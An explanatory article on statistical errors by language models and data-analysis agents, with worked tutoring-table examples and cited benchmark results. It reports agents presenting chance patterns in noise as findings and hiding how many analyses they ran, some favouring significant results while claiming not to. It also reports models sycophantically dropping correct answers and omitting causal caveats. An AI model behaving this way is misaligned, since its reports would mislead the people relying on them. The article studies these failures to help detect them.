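A standard calculation shows how much a prior should count. The 8-point gap in the tutoring table has a standard error of about 4.9 points, which means that the gap would typically vary by about that much from one sample of 400 pupils to another. Suppose that similar comparisons in other districts had found a gap of 3 points, with a standard error of 2. (These figures are invented too.) If the districts are comparable, each estimate gets a weight of 1 divided by its standard error squared:

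(8 × 1/4.9² + 3 × 1/2²) ÷ (1/4.9² + 1/2²) ≈ 3.7

The best combined estimate is 3.7 points, much closer to the earlier results than to the new table. With 800 pupils in each group instead of 200, the new data would carry more weight and the estimate would be about 5 points. So it can be right to rely partly on earlier evidence when writing the takeaway for a small study.

But 3.7 points is an estimate of the gap in general. The gap in this table is 8 points, whatever we knew beforehand. The models in bluffbench had to say what the plot showed, so their prior didn't justify reporting the opposite.

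Reporting the two answers separately also prevents double counting. Suppose a model reports only that "the data show a gap of 3.7 points", and a district official who knows the earlier studies combines that figure with them. The official would treat 3.7 as a new result and arrive at about 3.1 points, which counts the earlier studies twice and gives the new data almost no weight. Someone who saw the 8 and the 3 separately could combine them once, or decide that the other districts were too different to include.

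A reader also needs to know where the prior came from. An analyst can name the earlier studies, but a model may draw on a general impression from its training that nobody can inspect. A strong prior may also hide the results a researcher would least want to lose. Ma and colleagues warn that it can lead models to discount new scientific observations, which are often few and may depart from established knowledge.

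Altman and Couch found that telling a model to ignore everything it knows produces fairly accurate descriptions. They still reject this as a general solution because an analyst needs context to understand the data and to question a plot that looks wrong. Without background knowledge, a model could not tell that a reversed horsepower column was suspicious.

The country summaries should also separate what the chart shows from how good the result is. If the chart shows that unemployment fell, the summary should say so whether the country is Australia or South Sudan. Whether the fall is good enough may depend on the country, in which case the summary should give the reason so that readers can judge it. GPT-4o-mini treated a falling birth rate as good news for the Netherlands and bad news for Chad, and Mahbub and colleagues found no clear justification for the difference.

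For the reversed tutoring table, a takeaway that reported the data separately from the model's expectation might read: "In this table, tutored pupils passed less often than untutored pupils (54% vs. 62%). Comparisons in other districts showed the opposite, so check that the two rows have the right labels."

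## Telling a real difference from chance

A model can describe a pattern correctly and still mislead readers about whether it would appear in new data. With the tutoring table, that risk arises when the model generalizes from these 400 pupils to other pupils.

### What the tutoring table supports

The 8-point gap has a p-value of about 0.10. Its 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, runs from about −1.6 to 17.6 points.

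A model would be wrong to conclude from these numbers that tutoring works, because the interval includes zero. (Pupils also chose their own group, which is a separate problem.) It would be equally wrong to conclude that tutoring has no effect, because a p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that there is none. A better summary would be: "62% of tutored pupils passed, compared with 54% of the others. Among pupils in general, the gap could plausibly be anything from 2 points in favour of untutored pupils to 18 points in favour of tutored ones, so these results suggest a difference but don't establish it."

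"No effect" is the wrong conclusion because a study this small would usually miss a real gap. If the true gap were 8 points, only about 37% of studies with 200 pupils in each group would produce a p-value below 0.05. Statisticians call this percentage the study's power. Strong evidence that a gap is negligible requires a much larger study. With 20,000 pupils in each group and equal pass rates, the interval would run from about −1 to +1 points, which would rule out any gap large enough to matter to a head teacher.

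Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 200 pupils in each group, the observed gap must reach about 10 points for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If the true gap is 8 points, every significant result in favour of tutoring exaggerates it.

A single pupil can determine whether the p-value falls below the 0.05 threshold. If 127 tutored pupils had passed instead of 124, the p-value would have been 0.054. With 128, it would have been 0.042. The evidence is almost the same in both cases, but a model that goes by the threshold would report opposite conclusions.

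### Answers that flip at 0.05

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether models do this. "Dichotomania" is the habit of sorting results into significant and non-significant and treating the two groups as different in kind. McShane and Gal had already found it in academic researchers, and the new study put the same three multiple-choice questions to language models:

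- **Description.** Terminal cancer patients in group A lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and those in group B lived 7.5. Which group lived longer?
- **Prediction.** In a randomised trial, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. Is a new patient from the same population more likely to recover on drug A?
- **Decision.** Given the same trial, which drug should physicians prescribe?

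The versions of a question differed only in the p-value, which took ten values, including 0.049, 0.051, 0.099 and 0.101. Each model answered every version 100 times.

The description question has one right answer whatever the p-value, because the study followed every patient until death and 8.2 is more than 7.5. The p-value only helps to judge whether the gap would hold for other patients.

For five of the models, the table shows how many times out of 100 each chose the answer that favoured A, first at a p-value of 0.049 and then at 0.051.

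| Model | Description | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 → 94 | 100 → 31 | 100 → 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 → 94 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Some models also changed their answers at 0.10. GPT-4o recommended drug A 92 times at 0.099 and 36 times at 0.101.

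Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the description question had collapsed, but the model chose correctly every time when each answer option began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". Without those words, it apparently treated a question about the patients in the study as one about patients in general.

In 1,566 of 3,000 trials without the clarifying words, Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly answered that the two groups of cancer patients had lived equally long.

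The right answer to the prediction question is more debatable. McShane and colleagues favour drug A at every p-value. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is roughly 1 minus half the p-value, or 97.6% at 0.049 and 97.4% at 0.051. A stricter reader might choose "cannot be determined" because one trial can't settle the matter, but should then choose it at 0.049 too. Neither view justifies changing the answer when the p-value rises from 0.049 to 0.051.

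The researchers added six principles from the American Statistical Association as a warning, expecting them to help. One principle is that conclusions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. With the principles added, GPT-4o's choices of drug A in the prediction question at a p-value of 0.051 fell from 31 to 3, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 100 to 0. Adding only the principle about thresholds raised o3-mini's count from 0 to 37 but didn't solve the problem either. McShane and colleagues suggest that the principles may have backfired by drawing more attention to p-values.

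### Whether newer models still do it

McShane and colleagues ran the main tests in August and September 2024 on twelve versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and later added o3-mini. Newer models have superseded all thirteen, and nobody appears to have published a retest of the three questions on current models. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane speculated that models might make the mistake more often as they get better at imitating human writing, but nobody has tested this.

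The closest newer evidence is more encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?* (Staudt, 2026) tested seven models on analysing a survey of 134 Swiss schoolchildren. Knee pain affected 52% of those who rode kick scooters and 30% of those who didn't. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all chose a suitable test and interpreted the result well. The four smaller or open models got even the sample size wrong.

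The strongest models reported a p-value of 0.07, whereas the statistical software gave 0.12 because it applied a correction for small tables. (The same correction would raise the p-value for the tutoring table from 0.10 to 0.13.) Both 0.07 and 0.12 are above 0.05, and the expected answer was that the data didn't provide enough evidence of an association. The test therefore shows that these models can apply the threshold, but not whether they would change their answer when a p-value crosses it.

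A model that knows the rules may not follow them. In *Better ask ChatGPT?!* (Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil, 2025), GPT-4 correctly rejected 96% of 26 common misinterpretations of statistical tests when the prompt supplied some context, and 88% when it didn't. Yet in the prediction question, GPT-4 chose drug A 100 times at a p-value of 0.049 and once at 0.051. In *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, a 2026 preprint, six model configurations also rejected most of the false statements, but their explanations often introduced new errors, including a ritual reliance on thresholds. Reading the takeaways a model writes is therefore a better test than quizzing it about p-values.

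### Asking for "interesting patterns"

So far there has been only one comparison to interpret, but people often give a model a whole dataset and ask what is interesting in it. The number of comparisons then matters as much as any single p-value.

When there is no real effect, a valid test still gives a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. Across 20 independent comparisons with no real effects, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Suppose the district compared tutored and untutored pupils in 20 subjects and the model reported only the subject with the biggest gap. The p-value would look as strong as if the district had planned that one comparison from the start.

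Kucharski, an epidemiologist, tried such a request on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and described the result in *The era of the statisticAIn?* He had simulated a dataset of 100 imaginary people with five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour, all random noise. Claude Code reported that better-educated people took part in fewer leisure activities, with a correlation of −0.23 and a p-value of 0.019. It added a graph and a possible reason for a slight upturn among postgraduates.

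Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many things it had compared. Claude Code replied that it had run about 25 tests. It applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and got a corrected p-value of 0.475. It now concluded that nothing in the dataset was significant. The model could do the correct calculation, but did it only after a user who already knew the answer prompted it.

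A new session with the same data produced different findings, again with explanations. The main one was that women reported twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. That is surprisingly low for noise, because even testing all 55 pairs of variables would produce a p-value that small in only about one dataset in 180. In the first session, the agent had searched the same data and presented 0.019 as its strongest result. Either it made a mistake in one of the sessions or it missed the largest difference in the first, and Kucharski doesn't say which. The second finding would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 25 tests, so a correction alone may not protect the reader.

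### How often agents find something in noise

Larger experiments show that the result of Kucharski's single test wasn't a fluke. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single planned test would be significant about 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%.

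The request encourages this behaviour, because an agent that returned nothing would seem to have failed. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) used a more neutral request. Agents received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and the instructions explicitly allowed them to conclude that no forecast would beat the historical average. Four agents still reported a successful forecast in 16% to 44% of the 110 samples that contained no signal. A conventional test that corrected for multiple comparisons gave a false alarm in 8%.

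Liu then added one sentence telling three of the agents to report success only if they would reject chance at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried.

| Agent | False alarms, before → after | Real signals detected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

This instruction worked where the statistical association's principles had failed, perhaps because it gave the agents a specific rule to apply, although the models and tasks also differed. But it made the agents miss more real signals. Under the rule, GPT-6.1 Sol reported no successful forecast in 94% of the samples that contained a signal, so a user who read its negative answer as "there is nothing here" would repeat the "no effect" mistake.

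Agents that correct their own p-values don't solve the problem either. Gunsilius and colleagues explain that the agent chooses which analyses to count after seeing the data, so the correction can leave out much of the search. They propose rerunning the agent many times on random parts of the data to see whether it prefers an analysis when the result looks good:

corrected p-value = original p-value × (how often the agent picks the analysis when its result looks favourable ÷ how often it picks the analysis overall)

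In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its own search but still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Multiplying a p-value of 0.03 by 2.42 to correct for this would raise it to 0.07. In simulations, this kind of correction brought false alarms down to nearly 5%. But it requires running the agent many times, and it works poorly for open-ended requests like "find me something interesting", because the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice.

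A simpler check is to remove the pattern from the data and see whether the model still reports one. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled each column of eleven real datasets separately, which removed any relationship between the columns. They then asked GPT-5.2-Codex the same yes-or-no question about the real and shuffled versions, 100 times each. Sometimes it gave a strong yes on shuffled data, either because it misunderstood significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

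Only five of the eleven datasets produced consistently positive answers on the real data that were also clearly different from the answers on shuffled data. Yet a single run could produce a yes on any of the eleven. Asking for a confidence estimate helped little, because a supervising agent's estimates of how other runs would turn out were only weakly related to the actual results, especially on shuffled data.

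### What a takeaway should disclose

A reader can't judge a reported difference without knowing its size, its confidence interval and how many comparisons the model made to find it. The count should include abandoned tests and subgroups. It should come from the code the agent ran rather than the agent's summary, because Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes favoured significant results while claiming not to.

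The interval should also allow for the search. For the correlation of −0.23 in Kucharski's first session, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.41 to −0.04, which excludes zero. Dividing the 5% error rate by 25 tests gives a 99.8% interval, which runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.1. Claude Code's first answer could have honestly reported the result like this: "I made about 25 unplanned comparisons. The strongest result was a weak link between education and fewer leisure activities (correlation −0.23, interval −0.5 to +0.1 after allowing for the search). Chance could easily produce a link like this, so it should be tested on new data before anyone relies on it."

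## Turning a correlation into a cause

Pupils in the tutoring table chose their own group, a separate problem that ruling out chance would not solve. Suppose the district also has their earlier grades.

### An advantage that reverses

The district uses those grades to split the table into strong and weak pupils.

| Earlier attainment | Tutored pupils who passed | Untutored pupils who passed | Gap |
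|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 105 of 150 (70%) | 43 of 60 (72%) | −2 points |
| Weak | 19 of 50 (38%) | 65 of 140 (46%) | −8 points |
| All | 124 of 200 (62%) | 108 of 200 (54%) | +8 points |

Tutored pupils did better than untutored pupils overall, but worse when strong and weak pupils were compared separately. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Strong pupils usually pass with or without tutoring, and they make up 75% of the tutored group but only 30% of the untutored group, so the overall comparison is largely between strong pupils and weak ones.

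An analyst can correct for this by working out what the pass rates would be if both groups had the same mix of pupils as the whole table, 210 strong and 190 weak:

Tutored: (210 × 70% + 190 × 38%) ÷ 400 ≈ 55%

Untutored: (210 × 71.7% + 190 × 46.4%) ÷ 400 ≈ 60%

The gap is now about 5 points in favour of untutored pupils. A model that concluded from this that tutoring lowers pass rates would again be mistaking a correlation for a cause. Chance could explain the gap, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points in favour of untutored pupils to 5 points in favour of tutored ones. There may also be unrecorded confounders. For example, the weak pupils who signed up may have been the furthest behind.

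It also matters when pupils earned the grades. If they earned them before the tutoring began, splitting the table makes the comparison fairer. But if "strong" means a good mark in a mock exam halfway through the tutoring, the tutoring may have turned some weak pupils into strong ones, and splitting the table would hide that benefit. The numbers would be identical in both cases, so the district can't determine which table to trust without knowing the date of the mock exam.

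### Tests of causal reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 17 early language models could tell which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. Each question in the test, called Corr2Cause, listed the correlations among a few variables with names like A and B, then proposed a causal claim. The claim was valid only if it held under every causal structure that fitted the correlations. All the models performed close to chance.

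Corr2Cause is now mostly of historical interest for leading models. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) compared models by F1 score, which penalises both accepting invalid claims and missing valid ones. Random guessing scored 20 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 29. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 with a single prompt explaining a standard method, and 84 with the method divided into four prompts.

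Smaller models still struggle. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested open models that scored between 22 and 35 on Corr2Cause. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 35% of the paper's own questions in mathematical notation but only 20% in ordinary language, which is how most people would ask. Training on worked causal problems raised scores on both tests. By contrast, GPT-6 came first in one ranking of *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data-analysis agents, with a pass rate of 96%.

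Corr2Cause supplies the correlations, but an analyst has to find them in data. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark for that harder task. (Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both.) The benchmark has 75 questions about 15 common problems, including Simpson's paradox and false patterns caused by selection. For example, two unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients because either one can put a person in hospital. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the true effects.

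Ten models answered from the raw data, then again using code they had written. The best of them, o4-mini, earned 41% of the available points without code and 43% with it. Code helped more on questions about confounding and selection, where o4-mini rose from 41% to 62% and GPT-4.1 from 17% to 47%. The weakest models gained little or did worse, partly because their code often failed.

Each question came in five versions with progressively fewer hints. The easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all the problems, o4-mini's score without code fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest. Few users name the confounder when they ask about a table, so the hardest versions are closest to ordinary use. Some of the drop may come from the marking,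 which can reward details that the harder versions don't ask for.

CausalPitfalls also assumes that the variable that splits the data in its Simpson's paradox questions is a confounder. A model that always adjusted for every column could do well on those questions and still get the mock exam case wrong. Newer models have since replaced all ten models tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

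### The drink's name and the useless pill

Du and colleagues also ran a label-swap test. They generated two datasets, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. A drink improved health in one and harmed it in the other. They named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" in each dataset, which made four combinations.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial all four times, so each model was right in two of four cases. Changing only the name would have revealed the problem in GPT-4o and Gemini, but Claude would have passed because its answer never changed. Only reversing the data showed that Claude's answer didn't depend on the data either. With one reported verdict for each combination of name and dataset, the experiment illustrates the problem but can't give an error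 rate.

Models can also overuse a textbook explanation. Du and colleagues showed them real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether these revealed a bias towards male applicants. Every model attributed the difference in success rates to gender bias or to Simpson's paradox. A closer analysis supported neither. Women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields, as Simpson's paradox would require, and no field had a gap that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. (This doesn't prove that there was no bias, for the reasons given in the previous section.)

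In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used data with no correlation between treatment and recovery. They adapted the contingency-judgment task, which psychologists use to study how people come to believe in useless remedies. In their example, 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who didn't. The models received 1,000 scenarios of this kind, each listing between 20 and 100 patients one by one, and rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

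| Model | Median rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 20.5% |

On this scale, 50 meant "quite effective". The models rated invented and unnamed medicines at least as highly as real ones, so prior information about real drugs can't fully explain the ratings.

The ratings probably exaggerate the problem. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and they had no human group for comparison. The scale also had no option for "I can't tell", which would have been a reasonable answer because equal recovery rates among so few patients don't rule out a modest effect. That uncertainty could justify a low rating above zero, but hardly a 76. All three models date from 2024, and a retest should offer the answers "works", "doesn't work" and "the data can't show".

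### Doubts that models don't volunteer

A model that can reason about causes may still omit caveats about causation from its takeaway. Causal caution means withholding a causal claim that the evidence can't support and explaining why. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models' causal caution depends on how people phrase their request.

Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. In one, consultants who started using it spent 40% less time writing reports, but the firm may have changed its workflow at the same time. Each scenario had an academic prompt, which asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and a practical prompt from someone with a decision to make or a proposal to write. Four models answered each prompt ten times, giving 480 responses.

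Claude Opus 4.7 scored every response from 0 to 3:

- **0:** treats the correlation as causal.
- **1:** adds only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully".
- **2:** names a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder.
- **3:** also explains what evidence is missing, such as a control group.

A score of 2 or 3 counted as causal caution. In a second experiment, Okumura collected new responses to the practical prompts and followed each with one request: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The last column below covers only responses that lacked caution at first.

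| Model | Cautious, academic prompt | Cautious, practical prompt | Became cautious when asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 71% |

Okumura concludes that practical requests suppress caution that the models can express. The request to reconsider named no confounders, so the models had to come up with specific doubts themselves.

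But the two kinds of prompt differed in their data as well as their purpose. Five of the six practical prompts contained no data. In the scenario about job cuts, for example, the academic prompt reported a correlation of 0.61 between spending on AI and staff reductions, while the practical prompt only asked how to structure a proposal to use AI for reducing the workforce. Okumura left the figures out deliberately, to avoid changing the information along with the purpose. Each conversation started afresh, however, so models given those five prompts had no correlation to question.

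Only the report-writing scenario included a figure in its practical prompt, and the models were cautious in 34 of the 40 responses to it. Both Claude models and GPT-5.5 were cautious every time. In the other five scenarios, only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. The report-writing prompt also included the question "How should we judge this?", so either the figure or the request for an evaluation could explain the difference. A better experiment would give the same figures with both practical and evaluative questions. The study is good evidence that models help with a plan without questioning its causal premise, but weak evidence that they stop questioning data when the request is practical.

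The other limits matter less for a gap this large, but they restrict how far the finding applies. All the scenarios were about AI in business, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Ten runs of six prompts also provide much less variety than 60 different requests would. The judge was one of the models under test. Okumura checked 50 of its scores without seeing them first and agreed with 90%, but all 50 were for Claude Opus 4.7's answers to practical prompts.

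### Did the user ask for caveats?

People who ask for advice are not asking for a discussion of confounders. In one of Okumura's practical prompts, a supervisor has already ordered the department to adopt AI, and the user wants an implementation plan. Raising doubts about the productivity research would not help the user much.

The objection is weaker when the user will use the answer to persuade someone else. Another prompt asks how to explain the benefits of AI so that an investment committee approves it. The committee never agreed to have the caveats left out, and its decision depends on whether the benefits are real.

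Cautious advice can still be useful. A model could recommend introducing AI in half the teams first and comparing them with the rest, which would provide the missing control group. Similarly, the district could offer tutoring places by lottery for one term. A caveat is worth including if it could change what the reader does, and one sentence is often enough.

Too much doubt is also an error. All of Okumura's scenarios called for caution, so a model that doubted everything would have scored perfectly. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) included causal claims that the evidence did support. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted only 40% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%, and GPT-5.2 90%. Each model judged only 50 valid claims, so these figures are approximate, but the gap between the Claude models and GPT-5.2 is too large to be chance.

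Chang also found that asking a model to think again can make its answers worse. After models judged whether a piece of causal reasoning was sound, a user told them they were probably wrong and should rethink. GPT-5.2 abandoned 13% of its correct answers, and the two Claude 3.5 models abandoned about 75%. Okumura's request, by contrast, mentioned causal relationships and didn't suggest that the answer was wrong. Nobody has tested which difference matters, so a team that adds a "reconsider" step should also try it on results from randomised trials, where the model ought to keep the causal claim.

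### Inability or silence

An unsupported causal claim can come from a model that can't detect the problem or from one that can but doesn't mention it. The takeaway looks the same either way, but a model that can't detect the problem needs more training, better tools or replacement. If it can, changing the instructions may be enough.

One way to tell whether a model couldn't think of another explanation or just didn't mention it is to ask a direct question afterwards, such as "What else could explain this gap?" If the model then suggests that stronger pupils signed up for tutoring, it could have said so the first time. By this test, the current models in Okumura's study mostly left out explanations they could have given. The small models that Dai and colleagues tested do seem to lack some of the ability, since they failed even when asked explicitly about causes. The drink experiment can't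 show which was the case, because the researchers report no follow-up question.

Chang describes cases in which a model's written reasoning correctly identified the severity of patients' illness as a confounder, but its final answer still called the causal claim valid. Chang's remedy is a second model that checks, without seeing the correct answer, whether the first model's answer follows from its reasoning, and sends the answer back if it doesn't. This helped GPT-5.2 with questions about what would have happened under other circumstances, which it had been answering with "it depends" 92% of the time. It didn't help GPT-3.5, which couldn't produce coherent reasoning to check.

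Okumura suggests a similar split, with one agent writing the proposal and another examining its causal claims, but has not tested it. Showing the model the confounder may also help. In an experiment described in the section on verdicts, making the confounder visible in the data prevented factual shifts.

### How wording carries the claim

A takeaway can make a causal claim with a single verb. Researchers who study exaggeration in science reporting grade statements by how strongly they claim causation. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a scale with four levels, from weakest to strongest: no stated relationship, correlation ("is associated with"), conditional causation ("might cause"), and plain causation.

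The table below applies this scale to the tutoring results, assuming that pupils earned their earlier grades before the tutoring began.

| Takeaway | Claim | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "Tutoring is associated with a higher pass rate." | Correlational, but omits the reversal and sounds like a general rule | "In this exam, tutored pupils passed more often overall (62% vs. 54%), but less often than untutored pupils with similar earlier grades." |
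| "Tutoring is linked to exam success." | Also correlational, though "linked" can suggest a mechanism | "More tutored pupils passed, but more of them also had good grades before the tutoring began." |
| "Tutoring improves pass rates." | Causal and general | "These results can't show whether tutoring improves pass rates, because pupils chose whether to have it." |
| "Sixteen more pupils passed because of tutoring." | Causal, and credits tutoring with the whole gap | "Sixteen more pupils passed in the tutored group, but it had far more strong pupils, which could explain the whole difference." |

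Human writing gives models many examples of overclaiming to learn from. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used software to classify 81,132 conclusions from studies in which researchers observed people without assigning treatments, and found a causal claim in 31% of the conclusions. Some of those claims may have been justified, because careful methods can sometimes support a causal conclusion without a randomised trial.

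The common fix of adding "may" isn't enough, because "tutoring may improve pass rates" still presents tutoring as the likely cause and doesn't mention that stronger pupils signed up. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* also cites earlier research showing that general readers often struggle to tell conditional causal statements from correlational ones. A reader may therefore not notice that "is associated with" was chosen to avoid claiming a cause. The rewrites above don't depend on readers noticing the difference, because each one explains why the numbers don't show a cause.

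A reviewer who looks only for verbs like "caused" will miss some causal claims. "The effect of tutoring was 8 points" and "pupils benefited most in maths" both imply that tutoring caused the difference. So does a chart titled "The impact of tutoring", even if the text below it says only that the two groups differed.

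## How limits and hedges are lost when studies are summarised

When someone pastes a research paper into a chatbot, the model usually has only the text to work from, not the data. In that text, the researchers have chosen a tense, named the people they studied and added hedges, which are words such as "may" or "suggests" that mark uncertainty or limit a claim. A summary can lose all of these details even if every number is correct. The result is often an overgeneralisation, which states a finding for more people, places or conditions than the researchers studied.

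### Three changes that broaden a claim

Suppose the district published a paper on its tutoring results, and the abstract (the short summary at the top) included this sentence: "Among 400 pupils in one school district, 62% of those who chose tutoring passed the exam, compared with 54% of those who did not." A model could broaden this claim in three ways.

| Change | Summary |
|---|---|
| A quantified past-tense finding becomes a general present-tense one | "In this district, pupils who choose tutoring pass more often." |
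| The population or setting drops out | "Tutored pupils passed more often (62% vs. 54%)." |
| A description becomes a recommendation | "The district should offer tutoring to more pupils." |

The first summary makes an inferential claim that the confidence interval doesn't support. It also has no quantifier, so it could refer to most pupils or only some. Laypeople and scientists interpret such statements differently (*Generics in science communication*, 2026). The second summary doesn't show that the results come from a single district. It also replaces "chose tutoring" with "tutored", which removes the clue that the groups may have differed from the start. The third adds a judgement about costs and benefits that isn't in the original sentence.

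### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often models broaden claims. The study used 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, and some also wrote summaries of full medical articles, 600 in total.

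Two researchers classified every original and summary. They counted a text as "generalised" if it stated a result as a claim about a whole category with no quantifier, in the present tense, or as a recommendation. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them and largely agreed. They had no separate category for texts that left out the population studied, so the second summary in the table above would not have counted as generalised.

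Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means the model didn't receive the second request.

| Model | Plain request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
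| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Most of the errors made the conclusions broader. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 80 abstracts that had only restricted conclusions, and narrowed those of 3 of the 20 that were already general.

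Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in five of the six models that received the request, and roughly doubled the odds of one across the whole study. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more when they try not to, but they haven't tested this. The request didn't mention scope, and a model may not treat a change of tense as an inaccuracy. That could explain why the request didn't help, but not why it made generalised conclusions more likely. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference.

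The researchers compared the models with human writers using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.1 to 7.7). But the comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out the Claude models, whose summaries had stayed closest to the abstracts. The human summaries were also unusually careful, since specialists wrote them for other specialists. These results therefore don't show that AI in general exaggerates science five times as often as people do.

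The headline rates also depend heavily on verb tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown of the types of change for the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted abstract equalled the number that switched from past to present tense in every condition. Some of these switches matter little. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated" but kept the population and the cautious verb.

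### Retests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and nobody appears to have repeated the full study. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Matt Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's article. The models did not reliably broaden its claims. Grawitch calls this test anecdotal, and it covers only one article, so it is limited evidence.

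*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large retest, though it measures whether a rewritten sentence sounds more or less certain than the original, not whether its scope has changed. In the opening example, a radiology report gives lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the model's paraphrase presents it as the explanation. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the certainty of each pair of sentences without being told which was the original. Its ratings matched the average human rating better than a typical individual's did, although people often disagreed with each other.

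The table shows what happened when three recent models rewrote 397 scientific findings as newspaper sentences.

| Model | Became more certain | Became less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them, so not every model tends to exaggerate. Asking for a news story also encourages bolder language. But when the same three models were only paraphrasing sentences from radiology reports, each made about one in six sentences more certain and a smaller share less certain.

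Belem and colleagues also had five smaller models summarise whole abstracts, which is closer to what Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures are less reliable, because nobody has compared the judge's assessments with people's on this longer task.

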